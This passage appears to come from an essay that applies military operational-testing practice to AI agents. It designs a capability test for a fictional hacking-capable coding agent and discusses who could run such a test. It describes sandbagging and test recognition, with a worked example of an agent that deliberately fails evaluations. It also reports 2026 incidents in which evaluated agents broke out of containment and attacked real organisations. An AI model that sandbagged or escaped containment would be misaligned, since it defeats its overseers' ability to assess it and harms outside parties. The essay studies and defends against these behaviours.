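In a third experiment, *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including some of the most capable available, on 1,514 tasks that required them to find answers in files, databases, documents and web pages. Each model worked both alone and in a team, where a planner divided the job, specialists did the parts and a verifier checked their work.

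The effect of working in a team on accuracy varied by model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 often answered without looking at the data, and working in a team raised their accuracy by an average of 23 points, at four times the cost. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 already usually checked the data, and working in a team lowered their accuracy by 5 points.

In one task, Astra had to say whether any American metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Working alone, it found the right answer in four calls. In the team, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that nobody could determine the answer. Elsewhere the verifier was too lenient, approving 87 percent of the wrong answers from the three strongest models.

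In a team, the strongest models completed more of the expected steps, by 11 points, but gave fewer right answers. A developmental test that counted those steps would have recorded an improvement. Similarly, a sensor can detect its targets without helping the pilot win.

In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had similarly shown that an attacker who combined two models could get unsafe outputs far more often than with either model alone.

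### From "at least" to "at most"

The Army wants the Marten to hit at least a certain share of tanks, but some arguments for the safety of an AI system depend on showing an upper limit on what it can do. An inability argument, for example, is that a system is safe because it can't do some specified dangerous thing, such as break into a bank's network.

The rule derived earlier for a missile's unbroken run of hits also applies to an agent's unbroken run of failures. If an agent fails in all 59 attempted break-ins, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is below 5 percent. But almost everything else about the test has to change for agents.

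| | Buying a weapon | Arguing that an agent is incapable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system does at least this much | The system does at most this much |
| Result the developer wants | A high score | A low score |
| Effect of a badly prepared test | The weapon looks worse than it is | The agent looks safer than it is |
| People who should use the system | Typical troops | The most skilled people who might misuse it |
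| Meaning of one contrary result | A good missile can miss once | The agent can do it at least sometimes |

Suppose testers give an agent a broken search tool and nobody notices. In a weapon test, a similar mistake might delay a good missile while engineers looked for the cause. But if the test is meant to show that an agent can't break into a network, the agent's failure is the result its developer hoped for, so nobody has much reason to look for a mistake. The case for independent testers therefore carries over, but they need to watch for different tricks. A contractor can make a missile look better by firing it on clear mornings, while an AI developer can make an agent look harmless by giving it poor tools, vague instructions or too little time.

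The 5 percent limit applies only to the configuration and effort that the testers used. If each of the 59 attempts lasted an hour and the agent had no file for notes, the testers have learned little about an attacker who adds one, lets the agent work for a week and has a second agent check its plans. Likewise, the test office's finding about the Predator could not show how well the drone would attack once armed.

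Small choices in how a test is set up can decide the result. Orogat and colleagues gave an older model, GPT-4o-mini, a travel-planning task and a tool for looking up prices. When the instructions presented the tool as optional, the agent never used it and produced no valid plan. The agent used the tool and completed the task when the instructions named it as the way to get prices. An evaluator who tried only the first wording might have concluded that the agent couldn't plan a trip.

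A low score also doesn't show how much a better scaffold would help. In the experiment by Sourati and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar accuracy working alone, at 21 and 25 percent. Working in a team added 35 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and less than one for Gemini. GPT-5.5 had often failed alone because it hadn't looked at the data, while Gemini had looked and still failed. Making a lone GPT-5.5 agent take an action first, or use as many calls as the team, closed at most 37 percent of the gap. Testers could therefore have allowed more calls in the original set-up and still badly underestimated what the model could do.

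Long tasks magnify small improvements. If a break-in takes 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 61 percent of the time. Real agents can go back and correct mistakes, and their errors aren't independent, so these figures are rough. But a modest change to the scaffold could turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

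Attackers can also try more than once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A 5 percent limit may therefore be reassuring if the agent gets one try while a guard is watching, but not if it can keep trying. Missile buyers rarely face this problem, because each missile is expensive and the target tank can return fire.

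### What makes agents harder or easier to test

Unlike a missile, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, warn about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. They treat it as one form of scheming, where a model pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend and hides this from them.

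Researchers had mostly seen scheming in controlled settings where they gave the model a conflicting goal, though there was some preliminary evidence of scheming without one. Pistillo and Stix also point to signs that models were getting better at recognising evaluations, which makes it harder to build what they call real-world honeypots, situations that look like ordinary work but tempt a model to misbehave. They give no estimate of how often a model recognises a test or changes its behaviour as a result.

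Tests may mislead even when the agent sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and always fails those on purpose, but succeeds 30 percent of the time when it thinks the work is real. Its success rate in testing is then 3 percent, and the chance that it fails all 59 attempts is 0.97⁵⁹, or about 17 percent. If it did, the testers would report an upper limit of 5 percent on its success rate, although it succeeds 30 percent of the time in use. More tests would probably expose this agent, but not one that recognised every test.

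Memory causes a different problem. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea across several shifts. It passes on its own guesses from earlier shifts along with the observations, and the officer who takes over can't tell which is which. The agent's behaviour may have changed since its test even though its software hasn't, so the usual rule of retesting after a declared change would never apply.

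The Patriot's crews could have removed its clock error by restarting the computer. The Navy could likewise wipe the agent's memory, but it wants the agent to remember. The review suggests keeping a frozen copy of the system as approved, giving it a sample of the live inputs and comparing its decisions with those of the agent in service. Testers would know to look more closely if the difference grew, though this wouldn't prove that the agent had become worse, since the memory is partly there to let it learn.

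An agent's test results also go out of date faster than a missile's, because a company may change the agent's model in an afternoon and its staff may give the agent jobs that nobody mentioned during testing. Limiting the approved uses helps with honest mistakes, but an attacker will ignore the limits.

Testers can copy agents, which is a great advantage over testing weapons. The Army's operational test of the Marten used 20 live missiles and destroyed them all. Testers can start an agent 3,000 times from exactly the same state, and if it fails every time, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its success rate is about 0.1 percent. They can also go back to a failed run, change one tool or one message, and run it again to see whether that caused the failure. This would have helped the investigators of the Mark 14 torpedo, who took almost two years to separate three faults.

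Evidence from running many copies of an agent has limits. Running one break-in task 3,000 times shows a lot about that task but little about others. Tests with human users are as slow for agents as for the tank-finder. Emde and colleagues note that one run of a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can cost tens of thousands of dollars with a leading model. Attackers can also make copies. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

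### Moving from the laboratory to real work in steps

Pistillo and Stix propose that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use both developmental and operational testing for advanced AI models. They wrote the proposal for Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming and so has a professional interest in more such evaluations.

Under their plan, testers first examine a model in a controlled environment. They check whether it tries to disable oversight, copy itself to another computer, sabotage a task, lie or deliberately do badly. They also attack the safeguards around the model to find out whether the safeguards would prevent harm if the tests missed a problem. Pistillo and Stix compare the safeguards to a second parachute.

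Models that pass go on to realistic work, starting where mistakes matter least. A model with few permissions might first process routine, unclassified documents. If it behaves well, testers gradually give it more access and more important work.

If something suspicious happens, testers send the problem back to the laboratory. For example, a simpler and more trusted model might flag a strange message during an operational test. The testers would stop, save everything the model had seen up to that point, and run thousands of simulations from there to learn what it might have done next. AI testers could replay the moments before a failure as often as they liked, whereas the Javelin's engineers had to work out afterwards why missiles had stuck in their tubes.

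Agencies would set acceptable failure rates in the test and evaluation master plan before testing began. Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody yet knows the right threshold for scheming, so they would use the rates to identify clearly intolerable results. They suggest that the acceptable rate could be zero for some uses, such as warfighting. Testers can require zero observed failures, but no finite number of tests can prove that the true rate is zero.

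Starting with low stakes limits the damage from surprises, such as the three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Sending problems back also lets developers fix them before the agent has much access, which addresses the old complaint that operational testers arrive too late.

The plan's weakness is that good behaviour in easy work may be poor evidence of good behaviour in hard work. A model that schemes has little to gain from sabotaging routine paperwork. Pistillo and Stix themselves say that operational tests should give a model the opportunity and incentive to misbehave, and the early steps offer the least of both. Joint STARS had a similar problem over Bosnia, where a ceasefire gave its crews few attacks to direct. Each step up in access should therefore count as a new test. Months without trouble at one step can justify trying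 the next, but they can't replace testing the model there.

The proposal also focuses on models, although the realistic tests would include tools, permissions and users. If an agency changed the scaffold between two steps, it could not tell whether the model behaved differently because of the higher stakes or the new scaffold. The agency would need to record the whole configuration at each step.

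### When a test of the model is enough

A component test is sometimes enough to show that a weapon can't do its job. If the Marten's motor burns out so early that the missile can't travel beyond 800 metres, the Army doesn't need an infantry company to find out whether the missile can hit a tank at 2,500 metres. The same reasoning can support an inability argument when a model falls far short of what a dangerous task requires.

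Upper limits are easier than lower limits in this respect. To show that the Marten works, engineers need every part and every connection to work. To show that it can't work, they need only one essential part that fails. If a task requires several steps, and p₁ to pₙ are the chances that the agent completes each step after getting all the earlier ones right, then:

chance of completing the task ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

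Suppose a break-in requires the agent to find a new flaw in some software. Testers give the agent the correct results of all the earlier steps, good tools and plenty of time, and it fails all 300 attempts at this step. If the tests were representative and the agent was trying, its success rate at this step is below 1 percent, and so is its success rate for the whole break-in.

The step also has to be one that nothing else in the agent can do. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, so a test of its arithmetic doesn't show the limits of an agent that has one. Likewise, if a model can't find software flaws, an attacker can add a second model that can.

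The shortfall also has to be larger than the improvement a better scaffold might bring. Working alone, GPT-5.5 answered only 9 percent of the questions correctly in one of Sourati and colleagues' benchmarks, but teamwork raised its accuracy by 37 to 47 points on the benchmarks where it had often answered without using a tool. An inability argument is stronger for a model that fails even at much easier versions of a task, with expert help, than for one that merely has a low score.

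Sourati and colleagues found that combining several improvements to the scaffold gave a smaller gain than the sum of their separate effects. This is mildly reassuring for anyone trying to set a safe margin, although they tested only three kinds of improvement, all on data analysis.

Tests of the model alone are better for disproving an inability argument than for supporting one. If the model breaks into the test network, evaluators know the dangerous ability exists without having to build an agent. If it fails, they still have to consider what tools, other models and skilled users could add, which can change while the model stays the same. For example, someone might release a tool next month that does the one step the model couldn't, and the earlier failure would then no longer show that an agent built on that model can't break in.

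## What would an operational test of an AI agent require, and who could run it?

Suppose a company is about to release Plover, a coding agent that can work on a customer's software for hours with little help. The company claims that Plover can't complete one specified harmful task in more than 5 percent of attempts. The task is to get into a mock company's network without permission and copy a marked file. Plover's model sometimes gets most of the way there by itself, so a test of the model alone won't settle the question. Testers need something closer to the Marten's two weeks in the field. (Plover is imaginary, and so are the numbers in its test.)

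### Designing the test

The testers first record the model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, memory settings and running time that customers will get on release day. They then add, one after another, three upgrades that an outsider could plausibly make within six months: a longer memory, a set of extra security tools, and a second agent that checks Plover's plans. This gives them four configurations to test, the last with all three upgrades.

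The company has trained Plover to refuse requests like this one. But a refusal doesn't show whether Plover could do the task, and some users will get around it, so the company has to supply a version that doesn't refuse. Evaluators have wanted this kind of access for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post by a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, quotes the report on its early work with GPT-4, when it was part of a group called ARC. ARC wrote that it would need to test the final version and train it further before it could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

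Three groups of 12 people work with each configuration: typical customers, experienced programmers and security specialists. Each person makes about five attempts with every configuration. The testers build 20 mock networks of similar difficulty, so that nobody sees the same one twice, and keep them secret from the company.

Customers often leave a coding agent working overnight, so each attempt lasts up to 24 hours, and the user can spend up to three of those hours helping. The testers check the 24-hour limit with a few longer trial runs. If Plover is still making progress at the 24th hour, the limit is too short to support a claim about what the agent can't do.

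An attempt succeeds only if Plover copies the marked file out of the network. The testers also record the furthest step it reached, how much help it needed, what the attempt cost, and any sign that it recognised it was being tested. These measures don't count towards the 5 percent, but the people deciding on the release should know if an agent reaches the last step in half its attempts, because it needs only a small improvement to become dangerous.

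The testers also need to recognize failures that don't reflect Plover's ability. At the start of each day, Plover tries an easier network that it should be able to enter, and if it can't, the testers look for a broken tool. The specialists also make some attempts without Plover, which serve as a baseline, as the older Apaches did.

### Working the numbers

Four configurations and three kinds of user make 12 cells. By the 59-trial rule, if Plover fails all 59 runs in a cell, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate there is below 5 percent. The whole test takes 12 × 59 = 708 runs.

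Suppose that specialists using the third configuration, with the extra security tools, succeed in 30 percent of attempts. All other attempts fail, including those by specialists using the fourth configuration, where the second agent keeps rejecting the plan that works. The testers will see about 18 successes, all in one cell. The pooled rate is 18 in 708, or 2.5 percent, with an upper 95 percent confidence limit below 4 percent. The company could truthfully report that Plover had passed comfortably, even though specialists using the third configuration succeed almost a third of the time.

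The testers therefore judge each cell separately, by a rule they write down before the first run:

| Successes in a cell's 59 runs | Conclusion for that cell |
|---|---|
| 0 | The success rate is below 5 percent |
| 1 to 6 | The test hasn't settled the matter |
| 7 or more | The success rate is above 5 percent |

The test supports the company's claim only if Plover has no successes in any of the 12 cells. Having 12 cells doesn't make it easier for a dangerous agent to pass, because it must still pass in its worst cell. If Plover's true success rate in that cell is 5 percent, the chance of 59 straight failures is 4.8 percent, whatever the results in the other cells.

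The rule is hard on safe agents, though. Suppose Plover succeeds once in 1,000 attempts in every cell, which is 50 times better than the company claims. The chance of at least one success somewhere in the test is:

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁸ ≈ 51 percent

An agent this safe would miss the standard about half the time. If the budget allows, the testers could instead run 93 attempts in each cell and accept up to one success in each. That takes 1,116 runs and keeps the same 5 percent limit, but the safe agent would pass about 95 percent of the time.

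They have to choose between these rules in advance. If they plan for 59 runs, see one success and then decide to continue to 93, Plover gets two chances to pass. If the true rate in that cell were 5 percent, it would pass 7.5 percent of the time instead of 4.8 percent.

Another difficulty is that five attempts by one specialist aren't independent. Someone who has a good idea will use it all five times. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent runs the data are worth:

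effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number per person, and ρ is how similar one person's runs are, from 0 (no more similar than different people's) to 1 (identical). With 60 runs, five per person and ρ at 0.2, the data give about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the limit rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent. To get back to 5 percent, each group would need about 22 people. So 708 runs is the minimum for this claim, and a test in which each person does several runs may need many more.

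### Cheaper designs

With 30 attempts running at once, 708 day-long attempts take about 24 days. If computing costs $50 an attempt and the three kinds of user cost $40, $100 and $200 an hour, the total is about $276,000, of which 87 percent pays for people.

| Design | Runs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Spread 59 runs over all 12 cells | 59 | It limits only the average, and would miss the 30 percent cell entirely about one time in six |
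| Nine runs in every cell | 108 | It would catch the 30 percent cell 96 percent of the time, but nine failures show only that a cell is below about 28 percent |
| Specialists with the fullest configuration | 59 | It assumes that more equipment always helps, and would miss the 30 percent cell |
| Specialists with all four configurations | 236 | It assumes that less skilled users never do better |
| Written instructions in place of people | 708 | Nobody notices that the agent is stuck and suggests something else |

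Sourati and colleagues found that teamwork made some of the strongest models less accurate, so testers can't assume they know which configuration is the most dangerous. The third design may therefore not test the worst case, although that is its apparent advantage.

A reasonable compromise is to run nine attempts in every cell and then 50 more in each of the four specialist cells, for a total of 308 runs. This keeps the full 5 percent limit for the specialist cells and gives the other eight a rough check for anything alarming. The number of runs falls by 56 percent, but the cost falls by only 38 percent because the specialists' time is the expensive part.

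Whichever design they choose, the testers should rotate through the cells instead of finishing one before starting the next. With the 30 percent cell, the first success would then come after about 35 runs on average. One success is enough for the testers to withhold support from the company's claim, but they would need more runs to find out how dangerous the cell is.

### When the result expires

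The test covers only the configurations it includes, so the plan should list the changes that would invalidate the result. For Plover, these would include a new version of the model, new tools or permissions, a longer memory, and a running time beyond 24 hours. The list should also include a large price cut, since an attacker who pays half as much per attempt can make twice as many, and changes made by others, such as another developer releasing a tool that does the step that was hardest for Plover.

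Richard and colleagues recommend setting expiry conditions of this kind wherever testers can't produce the evidence, and making a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. If nobody is responsible, a company might list the changes that trigger expiry but never check whether one has happened.

They also separate the testers' work from the decision to field a system, which depends on need, cost and schedule as well as evidence. Somebody outside the test organisation usually makes that decision. They argue that if an agent changes in service, somebody has to make the decision repeatedly.

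### Keeping the agent on the range

A missile range has a cleared area, tracking equipment and a safety officer who can destroy a missile that strays. Plover's test needs equivalents of these, because an agent trying to break into a mock network may break into a real one.

This happened more than once in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

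A wave of similar admissions followed the Hugging Face attack, including one about an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Outside evaluators can have the same problem, though METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

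For Plover, containment would mean a network with no working route to the internet and only fake passwords and data inside it. Before the first run, a separate team should try to break out of it. The testers also need barriers between the agents, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another as well as from the outside world. A safety officer should watch the runs and have the authority to stop them without asking the person in charge of the test, who will be worrying about the schedule.

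Containment makes the test less realistic. Customers' copies of Plover can search the web. Without web access, Plover might fail only because it couldn't look something up, which would make it seem safer than it is. The testers can reduce this problem by giving Plover a large saved copy of the web pages it is likely to need. They should also state the restriction next to the result, as the Navy's jammer testers did when their ranges couldn't reproduce the most advanced enemy systems.

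If Plover escapes the test network, the testers should stop the run and warn anyone who might be affected. They should still count the run as a valid trial, because an agent that escapes a network built to contain it has probably shown more ability than the test was designed to measure.

### Who could run the test?

The Pentagon's test office had several kinds of independence, including the authority to approve test plans and report directly to Congress. Each possible tester of AI agents has some of these kinds of independence.

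| Tester | Access | Who pays | Who controls the plan | Who can publish | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | Full | The developer | The developer | The developer | Advice to the people who decide |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Donors, with free computing from Anthropic | METR judges the risks, but Anthropic chose METR | METR, subject to redactions | None |
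| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | Varies; METR and Transluce take no payment | OpenAI and the assessor agree the scope | The assessor, subject to redactions and other limits | None |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mostly by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | The institute, within the agreed access | The institute, within its agreements | None of their own |
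| Auditor under the White House accord | Left open | Left open | Left open | Reports go to a board committee | None |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and access to models | Taxpayers | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Can ask for a model's withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses |

The developer's own team knows Plover best and could start tomorrow, but it has the same conflict of interest as the Marten's programme manager.

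**METR at Anthropic** is the strongest private arrangement so far. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Six METR staff have office space and company computers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

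Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. That requirement would badly weaken a test like Plover's, because readers who see a published pass can't tell how many failures, if any, the company has held back.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests that an outsider with good access will sometimes disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public risk report understated how much AI development at the company was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.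 The test office and the Army similarly interpreted the M1A2's results differently. However, METR was reviewing the company's research, not testing a finished agent with users.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower terms. On 16 November the company named four: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access isn't comparable to that. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December to review the company's tests of how its models behave. Transluce can ask for more access and will report publicly which requests OpenAI turned down, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

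Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their own controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

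The limits on talking to employees matter because people inside a company often know which test was too easy. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

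The announcement came a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it disputed the wider claim that staff were afraid to talk to evaluators. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

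The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are publicly funded, so they could run an operational test without a developer's money. They may also have access to classified knowledge about attackers that a nonprofit lacks. But they were set up to test models with the developers' cooperation. If a company declines, or offers a model too late to test properly, neither institute has the power to reject a test plan, as the Pentagon's operational test office does.

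The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September, calls for independent assessment of whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could find that all of Plover's monitoring works without testing whether Plover can break into a network. The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

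Illinois will require audits from 2028, so companies there won't be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting it. How useful the audits are for checking a claim like Plover's will depend on whether auditors run their own tests or only check that a company followed its published procedures.

Only the European Commission has real power over release. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 92 and 93, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release. The Commission can act once it suspects a problem, whereas the test office must report before full-rate production.

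A company could copy that American rule without a new law. It could promise not to release Plover until an outside tester had sent the board a full report, and then decide for itself whether to release it, as the Pentagon does. Some parts of this arrangement already exist. The accord calls for a board committee to receive evaluators' reports, and Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such a committee is less independent than Congress, but its members would at least know what the testers had found before releasing the agent.

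For Plover, the best available tester would be a nonprofit with terms like METR's at Anthropic. The nonprofit would write the plan, keep the mock networks and publish the count for each cell. The company would supply the configurations, and a government institute could help check the containment.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and expertise

A developer large enough to build Plover can easily afford $276,000. It is less clear who else could pay. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a workable business model. If they depended on developers' fees, they would have a reason to keep those developers happy.

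METR relies on donations instead, and in an August funding update it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. That would pay for some 250 tests the size of Plover's if METR did nothing else, so money isn't an immediate obstacle for the best-known evaluator. A smaller evaluator might find it harder to turn down a developer's offer.

Delay is a more serious objection. A 24-day test could hold up a release while a competitor goes ahead, and if the company updates Plover every month, a full retest would take most of the time between updates. Building the mock networks during development would save some of this time. For later updates, testers could repeat only the cells that the change might affect, with a few surprise runs in the others. The results would be less certain, as they are with the "mini-OT" for military AI.

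John Strand, who owns a security testing company, gives companies a more self-interested reason to wait. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that a model going rogue is itself a business risk. That is easy to believe after 2026, but a company that expects its competitor to have the accident may not be persuaded.

The developers have a fair point about secrecy. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would be commercially damaging and help other companies go faster (ETV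 Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an auditor working in private has no agreed standard to apply. Outsiders can't help develop one if such redactions leave them with only the evaluator's conclusion.

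This problem is easier for Plover's test because the claim is narrow. The testers could publish the plan, the decision rule and the number of successes in each of the 12 cells while keeping the mock networks and the records of each attempt secret. Readers could learn almost nothing from those 12 numbers about how Anthropic or anyone else trains a model. An attacker might learn which tools to add, so if the result in one cell was bad, the testers could reasonably delay publishing its details until the company had fixed the problem.

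The shortage of experts may be the hardest objection to answer. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, and expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

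Krell is talking about auditing a whole company, and one test of one claim needs much less. Plover's test would take 708 hours of security specialists' time, or about a week and a half for 12 people. That is manageable once, but the company would probably make similar claims about several harmful tasks, other developers would make them too, and the specialists would have to come back after every important change. There may not be enough specialists, and the developers are also trying to hire them.
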